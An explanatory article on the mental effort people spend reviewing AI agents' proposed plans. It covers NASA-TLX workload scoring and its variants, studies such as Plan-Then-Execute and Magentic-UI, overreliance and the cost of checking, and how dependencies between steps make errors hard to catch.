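# The mental effort of checking AI-generated plans, and the displays that reduce it

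## Plan review and how its workload is measured

Plan review is the work a person does when an AI system proposes a set of steps toward a goal and waits for that person to approve, correct or reject them. Human-factors researchers have studied it among operators of uncrewed vehicles and military planners. More recent studies, mostly from 2025 and 2026, look at ordinary computer users and language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions and carry them out with tools such as a web browser. Both groups of researchers want to know how much mental effort the review takes and how many of the system's mistakes the person catches.

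Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent returns a six-step plan with an "Accept" button below it. The steps are to search for flights that leave on Wednesday and return on Friday, pick the cheapest fare, find a hotel near the venue, pay for the flight, pay for the hotel, and put both bookings in the calendar. The traveller can read the plan in ten seconds, but judging it takes longer because it requires thinking of things the steps don't mention. The traveller has to remember that the last session on Friday ends at six, realise that the cheapest flight home may leave at noon, and consider whether a ticket at that price is refundable.

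### Before, during and after the run

A reviewer can check an agent's work before, during and after a task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface, built at Microsoft Research, for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. In one example, an employee uses it to book a shuttle to work. Before the agent acts, the employee reads its plan as a list of plain-language steps, corrects the booking link, clarifies the pick-up spot and accepts the plan. During the run, the agent stops so that the employee can enter payment details and approve the booking. Afterwards, the employee reviews the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

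The reviewer has different information before, during and after execution. Before execution, the reviewer sees only what the agent intends to do, and the plan is easy to change. Mozannar and colleagues argue for settling misunderstandings at this point because a run can last from minutes to hours. But many of the facts that would expose a bad plan do not exist yet. During execution, the reviewer sees one concrete action, often with an actual price and date, but sees it in isolation and perhaps in the middle of other work. After execution, everything is available, including the final answer and the trace, which is the agent's record of its planned steps, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. However, the trace can be very long, and the agent may already have done something irreversible. In the Lisbon example, the reviewer can only suspect before the run that the flight home will be too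 early, sees the departure time during the run, and may find afterwards that the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

Studies of "oversight" or "verification" differ in which of these points they cover. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated planning from execution and compared four conditions with 248 participants: people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with twelve people using a live version of Magentic-UI, in which they could review plans, approve actions and check answers. Its two later studies used only finished runs, as did *HANSEL* (2026), a study of an interface for checking web agents' answers. A display that helps someone search through forty completed actions has no obvious use before the first action,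 so a result from one point in a run needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to another.

A person can also go from checking a result back to reviewing a plan. In Magentic-UI, this happens when the person asks a follow-up question about a finished task and the agent has to act to answer it, which starts a new planning phase.

### What workload means

Workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person relative to what that person has available. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, defines it as the cost to the human operator of accomplishing what a mission requires. The Lisbon plan is therefore light work for a travel agent at nine in the morning and heavier for a manager with three other AI agents waiting for an answer.

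The effort of reviewing a plan comes partly from the complexity of the problem and partly from how it is presented. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language-model agents can forecast people's workload, calls these intrinsic and extraneous load, terms from educational psychology. In reviewing the trip, comparing the flight time with the conference programme is intrinsic load, while scrolling through screenshots to find the flight time is extraneous. A better display can remove the scrolling, but the reviewer still has to make the comparison unless software does it, and then the reviewer depends on the software having done it correctly.

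Nobody has found the level at which workload becomes too high, which engineers call a "redline". In 2006, Hart thought the field was a long way from finding one that would hold across tasks, and twenty years later Kuo and colleagues still report no universal threshold. A workload score of 60 therefore does not show on its own that a reviewer was overloaded. It becomes informative when compared with another score from the same study, so many researchers have the same people use both displays being compared.

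### NASA-TLX and its two scores

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task or part of one. Kuo and colleagues cite a count of 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, including nearly 10% of the conference's papers in 2024. The index originated in aviation. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation, in which people rated 10 factors related to workload.

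The final version has six scales. According to NASA's manual for the computerized form, mental demand covers thinking, deciding, remembering and searching. Physical demand covers activities such as pushing and pulling, and temporal demand is time pressure from the pace of the task. Effort is how hard the rater had to work to reach their level of performance. Performance is how successful they think they were and how satisfied they are with the result. Frustration runs from secure and relaxed to irritated and discouraged. The rater marks each scale on a line of 20 equal intervals, which gives a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high number means the rater felt unsuccessful. The manual warns that this order has confused people.

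The original procedure has a second part. The rater sees every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times the rater picks a scale is its weight. Weights run from 0 to 5 and add up to 15. Two overall scores are then possible:

Weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Raw score = sum of the ratings ÷ 6

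A reviewer who has just worked through the Lisbon plan might answer as follows.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Sum | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66, and the raw score is 310 ÷ 6 = 51.7. The scores differ because this reviewer gave the most weight to the scales with the highest ratings, while physical demand, which had no weight, still lowers the raw score. A second reviewer with the same ratings but different weights (frustration 5, performance 4, effort 3, temporal demand 2, mental demand 1) would have the same raw score but a weighted score of 54.7.

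Researchers disagree on whether the weights are worth collecting. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two scores. The raw score was more sensitive than the weighted one in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest, so she advised that "you can take your pick". Most researchers in human–computer interaction have since used the raw score, because comparing the pairs takes time and the benefit is unclear. NASA's current page on the index still describes the overall score as a weighted average.

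Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of its own pairwise comparisons. They emailed visualization research groups an invitation to an online study. Each participant solved one chart-reading problem and rated its workload with one of three versions of the questionnaire: the six scales alone, the scales plus all 15 pairs on a single page, or the scales plus the pairs one after another, which is closest to the original. Everyone then completed a full NASA-TLX about the version they had just filled in. Of the 34 people who responded, 20 finished: ten with the scales alone, seven with the pairs one after another and only three with the pairs on a single page.

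The median time to fill in the questionnaire was 81 seconds for the short version and 156 seconds for the long one. The average workload of filling it in was 43.1 for the short version and 52.4 for the long one, and time pressure contributed little to that difference. Median frustration rose from 40 to 70, which the researchers suspect was due to the long series of pairs, shown one at a time with no indication of how many remained. The single-page version took 118 seconds and had a workload score of 43.3, a promising result, but one based on only three people.

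Their other finding concerns the scores for the chart problem. The long group's raw score was 51.8, and its weighted score was 65.3 because participants gave mental and temporal demand the most weight. The short group, which had no weights, scored 50. A reader comparing the published totals of 65.3 and 50 would conclude that one group had found the problem much harder, although the two groups' ratings were nearly alike. The samples are too small to say much about differences between the groups, but the gap between 51.8 and 65.3 comes from one set of ratings by the same seven people. It doesn't show which score is closer to what they experienced. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the weights as a record of what made the task heavy for each person. In a longer experiment, weighting also adds less time than it might seem, because the manual allows one set of weights to be used for several versions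 of a similar task, such as the same kind of plan on two displays.

### Shortened and altered versions

Many studies of agents leave out more than the weights. *AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a debugging tool for developers of software agents, dropped physical demand because it does not apply to work at a computer. The reason is sensible, but the omission changes the score. Without the rating of 10 for physical demand, the Lisbon reviewer's raw score rises from 51.7 to 60, although the reviewer felt the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) also left out the physical scale, and it reworded the other five as first-person statements such as "I had to work hurriedly and felt time pressure."

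The direction of the performance scale also causes problems. A high mark on the original scale means failure, but one of those rewritten statements says that the task went successfully, so agreement means success. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports mean performance ratings between 84.2 and 89.2 and interprets them as high success. On the original scale, the same ratings would mean that people thought they had done badly. The problem is smaller when researchers report each scale separately and state how they read it. If they average a reversed performance rating with the other scales without correcting it, greater success raises the workload score. For the Lisbon reviewer, the performance rating would change from 40 to 60 and the raw score would become 55.

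The range of the rating scales also varies. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of people teamed with machines, used scales of 1 to 7. A study by He and colleagues used −7 to 7. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), in which people steered a swarm of robots, averaged six 21-point scales and reported means of 9.66 with one interface and 11.87 with the other. On the usual range, 9.66 is about 43 if the points run from 1 to 21 and about 48 if they run from 0 to 20. Some researchers add the six ratings without dividing, which gives the Lisbon reviewer a score of 310.

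Comparisons within one study are still valid with a modified questionnaire, provided that everyone filled in the same form. In *AgentStepper*, average frustration was 5.4 for developers without the debugging tool and 2.4 for those with it, and the missing physical scale does not affect that difference. Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Hart thought that fitting the scales to a task could be an excellent strategy, but she wanted researchers to validate the new instrument before using it, and complained that calling every variant "NASA-TLX" made the evidence hard to combine.

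Even the complete questionnaire has the weaknesses of any self-report. People rate a task partly by comparison with the one before it, and they use a wider or narrower range of the scale depending on the session. They also give the ratings after the work, although NASA reports that little information was lost when people rated a task later while watching a replay of it. A reviewer's memory of the effort also provides no information about steps the reviewer never looked at.

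### Review time, second tasks and bodily signals

Review time is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread, since a quick approval may come from a clear plan or from a reviewer who did not read it. Kuo and colleagues point to a related problem with error rates, which can stay low under heavy demand because the person is working much harder. Studies also differ in what they include in review time, sometimes within the same paper. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the time that participants spent thinking aloud and typing their reasons, and the averages for three displays ranged from about 390 to 525 seconds. In their third study, timing stopped when the participant submitted a verdict of yes or no, a timer turned red after five minutes, and the averages were 221 and 233 seconds. The tasks also differed, so the lower averages in the third study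 should not be read as faster review.

Review time is more informative when compared with the time the person would need to do the task alone, because an agent saves the user no time if checking its work takes longer than doing the task. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to estimate how long the task would take them alone.

Researchers can estimate a reviewer's spare capacity by adding a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds while reading the plan. Slower responses suggest that the plan is taking up more attention. The method is somewhat realistic for agent users, since eight of the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wanted to do other things while the agent ran. However, listening for the tone takes effort and can raise the workload being measured. The method also doesn't show which step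 of the plan was difficult.

Physiological measures include heart activity, eye movements, pupil size and electrical signals from the brain. Researchers can record these throughout the review without pausing it for questions. An eye tracker can show which steps the reviewer looked at and for how long, but not whether the reviewer understood them. According to Kuo and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which signal is the most reliable, and many lack access to the equipment. Only 6% of the 550 studies in Hart's survey included such measures.

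### Workload beside accuracy

A reviewer who accepts every plan unread would have a low workload on all of these measures. They would give low ratings, finish the review in a second or two, and have plenty of attention left for the tone. Conversely, Hart notes that people can perform well on a hard task but strain themselves unacceptably to do it, and that watching something that rarely changes can look undemanding but be exhausting because it is boring.

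A study of a review aid therefore needs a separate measure of whether the reviewer reached the right verdict. *HANSEL* has one research question about the time and effort of verification and another about whether its 14 participants verified correctly. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using a redesigned display found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident than people using the old display.

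Researchers need to count verdicts on right and wrong plans separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors a reviewer caught. If three plans out of ten are wrong, a reviewer who accepts all ten is right 70% of the time but catches none of the errors.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Plan is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection, or a repair if the change fixes the fault |

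Overreliance is accepting a plan or result that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting, or needlessly changing, one that is right. He et al. use slightly broader definitions that also consider the person's own ability, so relying on a system that performs worse than the person would is overreliance, and failing to rely on one that performs better is underreliance. A warning that makes people suspicious of every plan will reduce overreliance but may well increase underreliance, and a study that contains only faulty plans would detect only the first effect.

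Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does. Trust is calibrated when the person trusts a good plan and distrusts a flawed one. To measure this, He and colleagues compare each user's yes-or-no answer about trusting the plan with an expert rating of it. Trust and reliance often match, but they can differ. For example, one participant using Magentic-UI to price aquarium tickets noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but let the result stand.

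The table assumes that somebody knows which plans are right, but this can be hard to determine for everyday tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to accept "insufficient information" as a correct verdict on some of their tasks because the evidence did not settle the matter. In their first study, a participant who had asked for all of a website's tuna appetizers noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". A strict scorer would count this as overreliance, even though the participant had seen the error and decided that it did not matter.

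## What a reviewer does and where the effort goes

The participant could notice the missing tuna appetizer only by remembering the request, reading the answer and comparing the two. Reviewing a plan involves seven tasks: recalling the goal, reading the steps, checking each step, checking how the steps depend on one another, looking for what is missing, deciding, and editing. Reviewers move back and forth between these tasks and can skip most of them without anyone noticing.

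### The stages of a review

Recalling the goal means remembering the whole request, including conditions the user didn't state. One request in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment is for a week in Japan with seven sights, a fixed date for one of them, set times for leaving and returning, and hotels under 10,000 yen a night. *Plan-Then-Execute* counts 11 separate items in this request and cites the classic estimate that most people can handle five to nine at once. When reviewers forget the request, they start checking whether the plan is sensible instead of whether it does what the user wanted. In another task, the user has a meeting next Wednesday and asks for flights to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. The plan books those flights, and the researchers scored it as perfect, though a human assistant would probably have asked about the date.

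Reading the steps is hard because plans are long and have several levels. The agent in the experiment wrote 18 lines to book one television repair. The reader has to remember which heading each detail belongs to, and may be tempted to read only the headings. One plan for setting an alarm has the heading "Set the alarm for every day", but the line below it correctly gives Monday to Friday. A reviewer who reads only the headings would think the plan has the wrong days, and would miss a real error if the heading were right and the detail wrong.

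To check a step, the reviewer compares it with something outside the plan, such as the airline's refund rules in the Lisbon example. The check fails when the reviewer lacks that knowledge and goes by how reasonable the step sounds. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem, but only 59.1% felt able to verify the answer to a complex one. Participants were judging their own ability, which may be lower than they thought.

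A plan can be wrong even when each step looks reasonable. One user in the experiment gives the last five digits of a credit card and asks the agent to look up the debt, pay it from a savings card and list the coming bills. The steps are in a sensible order, but the payment requires the full card number, and no earlier step finds it. To notice this, the reviewer has to keep track of what each step needs and what the previous steps have produced.

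The missing look-up is also an omission, and omissions are hard to find because no line on the screen is wrong. The reviewer has to work out what the plan should contain and compare that with what it does contain. In a study by He and colleagues, people who could edit plans had a button that listed the agent's possible actions and the details each one required. Opening the list could have shown that a card number was needed, but only to someone who already suspected something was missing.

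The reviewer may have to turn several partly resolved doubts into one verdict. A doubt that seemed serious at step two is easy to forget by step nine. The reviewer can also easily count a step as checked because nothing looked wrong with it.

After editing a plan, the reviewer has to check part of it again. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool for teams of agents and a study of 13 people who used it. A user can change a step by hand, which alters only that step. If the user comments on the whole plan, the language model rewrites it and may change steps the user has already checked. If the user comments on a selected part, the rest stays the same. But the model sees only that part with its inputs and outputs, so the user still has to check that the new part fits the rest of the plan.

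### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

He and colleagues studied four groups of 60 to 64 people, who took part in planning only, execution only, both or neither. Everyone did the same six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and three of its six plans were flawed. People who took part in planning could reword, add, delete or split steps. Those who took part in execution saw one proposed action at a time and could approve it, comment on it or enter a different one by hand.

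The agent turned each numbered main step into exactly one action. The first plan put buying euros and selling dollars under a single step, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. They counted a participant's trust in a plan's outcome as calibrated if the participant said yes to a plan that scored 5 or no to one that scored less.

| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Plan score before editing | Mean score in the two editing groups | Calibrated trust in the plan, four groups | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involvement in both |
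|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two actions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0.11–0.27 | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Missing look-up | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair | Surplus final step | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 0.03–0.10 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | None | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 0.80–0.97 | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.82–0.90 | 98% | 90% |
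| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 0.75–0.85 | 6% | 22% |

Being involved increased participants' workload. Taking part in planning had a significant effect on mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, while taking part in execution affected the performance and effort scales. The effects probably differ because someone editing a plan has to imagine what each step will do without any feedback, whereas someone supervising execution sees each action and its result but has to keep intervening. Participants specified an action by hand 445 times. They filled in NASA-TLX only once, after all six tasks, so the ratings don't measure the workload of individual plans or stages of the review.

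The extra work did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. Average calibrated trust was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Half the plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also score about 0.50. Being able to edit plans did lower people's confidence in them, compared with the fully automatic group.

The trust scores were based on the quality of the written plan, which did not always match the outcome. The credit-card plan was missing a step but still gave a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable even though it counted as miscalibrated. Trusting the Japan plan counted as calibrated because the written plan was perfect, yet it failed in 94% of automatic runs, mostly because the agent chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The low scores on flawed plans are therefore better evidence that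 people overlooked faults in the text than that they misjudged how the task would turn out.

Editing lowered the average plan score from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. Part of the drop occurred because a plan that already scores 5 can only get worse. Of the 121 participants who could change plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Deleting a step also removed the lines beneath it, which often held dates and amounts that the agent needed, and participants complained that they could not undo mistakes. Some also found the plans far too detailed, so they may have cut lines that looked like padding. He and colleagues had already excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans each, so the drop among everyone who took part was probably somewhat larger.

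The currency plan improved because its fault was unusually easy to repair. The tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step, the fault was visible in the text, and the interface had a button for splitting a step. Even so, few reviewers fixed it. If a full repair raises the score from 2 to 5, averages of 2.3 and 2.4 mean that 10% to 13% of reviewers made it, matching the 10% and 13% of runs that then succeeded. The credit-card plan was missing a step, and its average score fell slightly.

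The study appeared in 2025 but used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model, so its results are limited evidence about current agents. Even with a plan that scored 5, the agent reached a correct result only two-thirds of the time. Nearly all of those failures occurred because the agent got details of an action wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. The limit of one action per step was also specific to this software. An agent that could take several would have sold the dollars as well, and the flaw in the currency plan would have done no harm. A newer model would presumably write fewer flawed plans, and reviewers might find the remaining faults harder to see. People's readiness to trust a well-organised plan, and to change one that needed no change, depends less on the model, though the rates could differ.

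*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, draws a general rule from the experiment, that the agent should plan automatically and the user should supervise execution. He et al. also thought that involving users in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. The averages give the rule little support. Results were correct 53% of the time when people only supervised execution, 47% when they only edited plans, 56% when they did both and 54% when they did neither. Supervising execution produced a significant gain in one task, the trip to Japan, where people could reject the wrong itinerary. Even there, more than three-quarters of those runs failed.

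### When a check is worth making

Many participants may have decided that careful checking was not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly such a choice. People weigh the effort a task takes against what they gain by getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when the effort seems too great.

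A simple formula illustrates the idea. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

p × d × L > c

In an invented example, a step has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 60% of errors, and a missed error wastes 20 minutes. The expected saving from the check is 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, so it is worth making if it takes half a minute but not if it takes a minute. A one-minute check is worth making only if the chance of an error is above 1 ÷ (0.6 × 20), or about 8.3%.

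A reviewer who follows the same reasoning can let many errors through. If a plan has ten such steps and errors are independent, the chance that at least one step is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Skipping all ten one-minute checks saves ten minutes and gives up an expected six, so it is the better choice on average, but an experimenter would record overreliance in about two plans out of five.

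Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, where tracing the route without help took the most effort. With the path written out in words instead ("left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as with no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the formula, the highlighting lowered c and the bonus raised L.

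The size of the bonus matters when interpreting the Plan-Then-Execute results. On top of about £8.10 an hour, He and colleagues paid an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result, equal to 22 seconds' pay. They considered the incentive sufficient, but a person with a real credit-card bill to pay has more to lose. Outside the laboratory, people report adjusting their checking to the stakes. The 192 users studied in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often verified output that mattered to them professionally or personally and typically accepted answers to minor questions unchecked.

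A reviewer also has to choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that takes k minutes on average to find an error, if there is one. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above k ÷ (L − R), where L is the time lost if the error is missed and R is the time needed to repair it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, the reviewer should stop when the remaining chance falls to 0.85%. That means checking for about nine minutes if the work is wrong 5% of the time, and about twelve if it is wrong 10% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. A better AI system therefore saves this reviewer time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until it is good enough not to check at all. Making errors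 easier to find does reduce them, because the reviewer then keeps checking until the remaining chance of an error is lower.

### Where the account breaks down

The calculation requires a reasonable estimate of p, which reviewers often lack. If the step in the earlier example is wrong 10% of the time, the one-minute check is worth 1.2 minutes, but a reviewer who believes the figure is 5% will still skip it. With Lijo's numbers, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of visible working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, provided errors are common enough that they still do some checking. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment, using AI models rather than people as reviewers. When told that a drafting system erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewing model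 checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

There are signs that people make the same mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts less and did worse when they had access to AI. In another study it cites, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, some of them because the answers "sounded reasonable". According to research cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), explanations make people agree with AI output more often whether or not it is correct. In the mazes, following the highlighted path exposed the error. A fluent reason for choosing a flight may only make an error seem less likely, without making the choice easier to check.

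The chance of catching an error, d, also differs between reviewers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. It shows mathematically that when two workers have almost equal checking ability, one can verify the output while the other passes it on unchecked. In the invented example, if the check takes 0.58 minutes, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors should check every step and one who catches 55% should check none. The paper also separates the worker's loss from the employer's. An employee who bears little of the loss from a wrong booking may reasonably skip a check that the company would want. A more accurate estimate of the error rate would not necessarily change that employee's decision.

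The maze studies also have several limits. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that their task had low stakes and a single correct answer, that some participants enjoyed it, and that the explanations were perfect. Plans for a trip or a repair rarely have one correct version. Checking may also take more effort over a day's work, as people tire and check less well.

Finally, the formula applies only to checks that the reviewer thinks of making. Someone reading the credit-card plan could estimate the effort of checking the payment amount and decide whether to do it. But the plan omits the look-up for the full card number, and a reviewer who never thinks of that step can't decide whether to check for it. A higher bonus would help only if it led the reviewer to spend longer working out what the plan should contain.

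## How the structure of a plan changes the effort

The fault in the credit-card plan was in how its steps fit together, not in any single step. The difficulty of reviewing a plan therefore depends on the connections between its steps as well as on the number of steps.

### Parts and connections

Robert Wood's *Task Complexity* (1986) proposes a measure called component complexity, which grows with the number of distinct acts a task requires and the number of distinct pieces of information a person must process to perform them. Repeating an act adds little, so a plan that pays ten invoices in the same way has ten steps but only one distinct act, while the six steps of the Lisbon plan involve searching, choosing, paying and filling in a calendar. Named items also add information to process. The trip to Japan, with its seven sights, fixed dates and price limit, gives a reviewer much more to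 match against the request than the alarm does.

Wood was describing tasks that people do themselves, but here the agent will pay the ten invoices and the reviewer only has to decide whether it should. The reviewer still has to look at ten amounts and ten account numbers, so the number of items probably applies better to reviewing than the number of acts does.

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and other educational psychologists developed to explain why some material is hard to learn, also accounts for the connections between parts, known as element interactivity. Elements interact when a person can't understand one without holding the others in mind. A student can learn the symbols for ten chemical elements one by one, which takes a while but is never difficult. Balancing a chemical equation involves fewer items but is harder, because changing one number affects the rest. Checking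 a plan to send the same reminder to ten people is like learning the symbols, while checking the credit-card plan is like balancing the equation.

What counts as one element depends on the reader. A travel agent knows the routine of searching for a flight, choosing a fare and paying, and can hold it in mind as one element. Someone who rarely travels has to keep track of three steps and the details that pass between them. Estimating the effort of checking a plan therefore requires knowing the reader as well as the text.

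Both ideas describe the plan itself, not how a screen presents it. Spreading six steps over four screens makes the review harder without adding a step. Collapsing them under two headings makes the plan look simpler, but the agent still carries out six steps and can go wrong at any of them. Intrinsic load falls only if the agent proposes a simpler plan or the reviewer accepts some of the connections without checking them.

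### Counting the dependencies

If any step can affect any other, a plan with n steps has this many pairs to consider:

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The six steps of the Lisbon plan make 15 pairs, and the 18 lines an agent wrote to book a television repair would make 153. These are upper limits, since most pairs of steps are unrelated, but a reviewer has to think about a pair at least briefly to rule it out.

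Grouping the steps of a plan reduces the number of pairs the reviewer has to check. In the Lisbon plan, searching for flights, choosing a fare and paying for it can form one group, and finding a hotel, paying for it and filling in the calendar can form another. Each group contains three pairs of steps, and one link joins the groups because the calendar entry depends on the flight details. The reviewer has 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 pairs to check instead of 15.

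The saving is real only if no hidden dependency crosses the groups. Nine pairs have one step in each group, and the reviewer checks only one of them. Suppose the cheapest flight on Wednesday is an overnight one that lands on Thursday morning. The traveller doesn't need a hotel on Wednesday night, but the fare and hotel choices are in different groups, so a reviewer who checks only the seven pairs will never compare them. A heading such as "Hotel" encourages the mistake, because it implies that everything below it concerns only the hotel. Both the saving and the risk grow with the length of the plan. Twelve steps make 66 pairs, and a reviewer who sorts them into four groups of three joined in a chain checks 15 pairs and leaves the other 51 unchecked.

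Some faults don't show up in any pair of steps. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a counsellor who has to escort three relatives, A, B and C, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. B must not be left alone with either of the others. The obvious plan takes B first, then A, then C. It breaks the rule when the counsellor goes back for C, because A and B are then alone in the counselling room. Moving B, moving A and going back cause the problem together, and no two of these steps would cause it without the third. In a plan that works, the counsellor brings B back to the waiting room after delivering A, takes C across, and then returns for B. A reviewer reading that plan one step at a time could easily mistake the trip back with B for an error and delete it. Six steps contain 20 groups of three in addition to their 15 pairs, and nobody is likely to check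 them all.

The same difficulty affects security. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn that the effects of an agent's actions can each seem plausible but be catastrophic together. A fluent plan can also put steps in the wrong order, such as opening someone's data before checking who is asking for it.

### Levels, branches and assumptions

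Nesting can make a review easier or harder. Accurate headings let a reviewer skip the details of any part that seems routine. If the headings are inaccurate, as in the alarm plan, the reviewer has to read every level. Nesting can also put steps that depend on each other under different headings.

Each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of ways a plan can run, so a plan with three conditions has eight possible runs. In an example from *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated household has to heat a tomato and throw it away. One branch of its plan starts at the fridge and the other at the countertop. Together the branches have 13 steps, but the last five steps of each are the same, so the reviewer has to either read them twice or notice that they match. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*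 (2021) describes software that places two plans side by side and highlights the actions that differ. Users of the software wanted a deeper explanation of the differences, and the paper proposes leaving out what the plans have in common, but doesn't test this.

An unstated assumption adds to the reviewer's workload only if the reviewer thinks of it. The Lisbon plan, for example, depends on the traveller's card having enough credit for both payments, but doesn't mention this. A reviewer who doesn't think of it will find the plan easier to check, but may approve a plan that will fail halfway.

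A plan also takes more effort to judge when it differs from what the reviewer would have done. A reviewer who had the same approach in mind can compare the two quickly, but one who expected a different approach has to work out whether the agent made a mistake or used information the reviewer doesn't have.

There is very little direct evidence on how much each of these properties adds to a reviewer's workload. Few experiments have given people plans that differ in only one property, such as length or nesting, and recorded the workload and accuracy for each. The *Plan-Then-Execute* study used plans of different lengths but collected a single NASA-TLX rating for all six tasks. The closest studies in subject are four from Arizona State University on automated planning, the branch of AI in which software works out a sequence of actions from a formal description of the world. They vary what people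 learn about a robot's plan, in what order and when, but none varies the plan's length or nesting and measures the workload.

### Plans that match what the reviewer expects

In these studies, a "model" describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, what it changes and how much time or other resources it uses. The robot plans with its model, and the person judges the plan with their own. If the robot's model includes a collapsed wall that the person's map still shows standing, the robot's best route through the gap looks impossible to the person.

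The robot can deal with the mismatch in two ways. It can choose an explicable plan, which is as close as possible to the best plan in the person's model even if the robot knows of a better one. Or it can keep its own plan and correct the person's model. The correction is complete when

cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in that model

A minimally complete explanation corrects as few of the user's beliefs as it can while still explaining the plan. Suppose the Lisbon agent proposes a bus from the airport, but the traveller expected to take the metro. The agent knows that the metro is closed for repairs, the registration desk has moved and the hotel has a new name, and the traveller knows none of this. A minimally complete explanation would mention only the closure, because that is enough to explain the bus.

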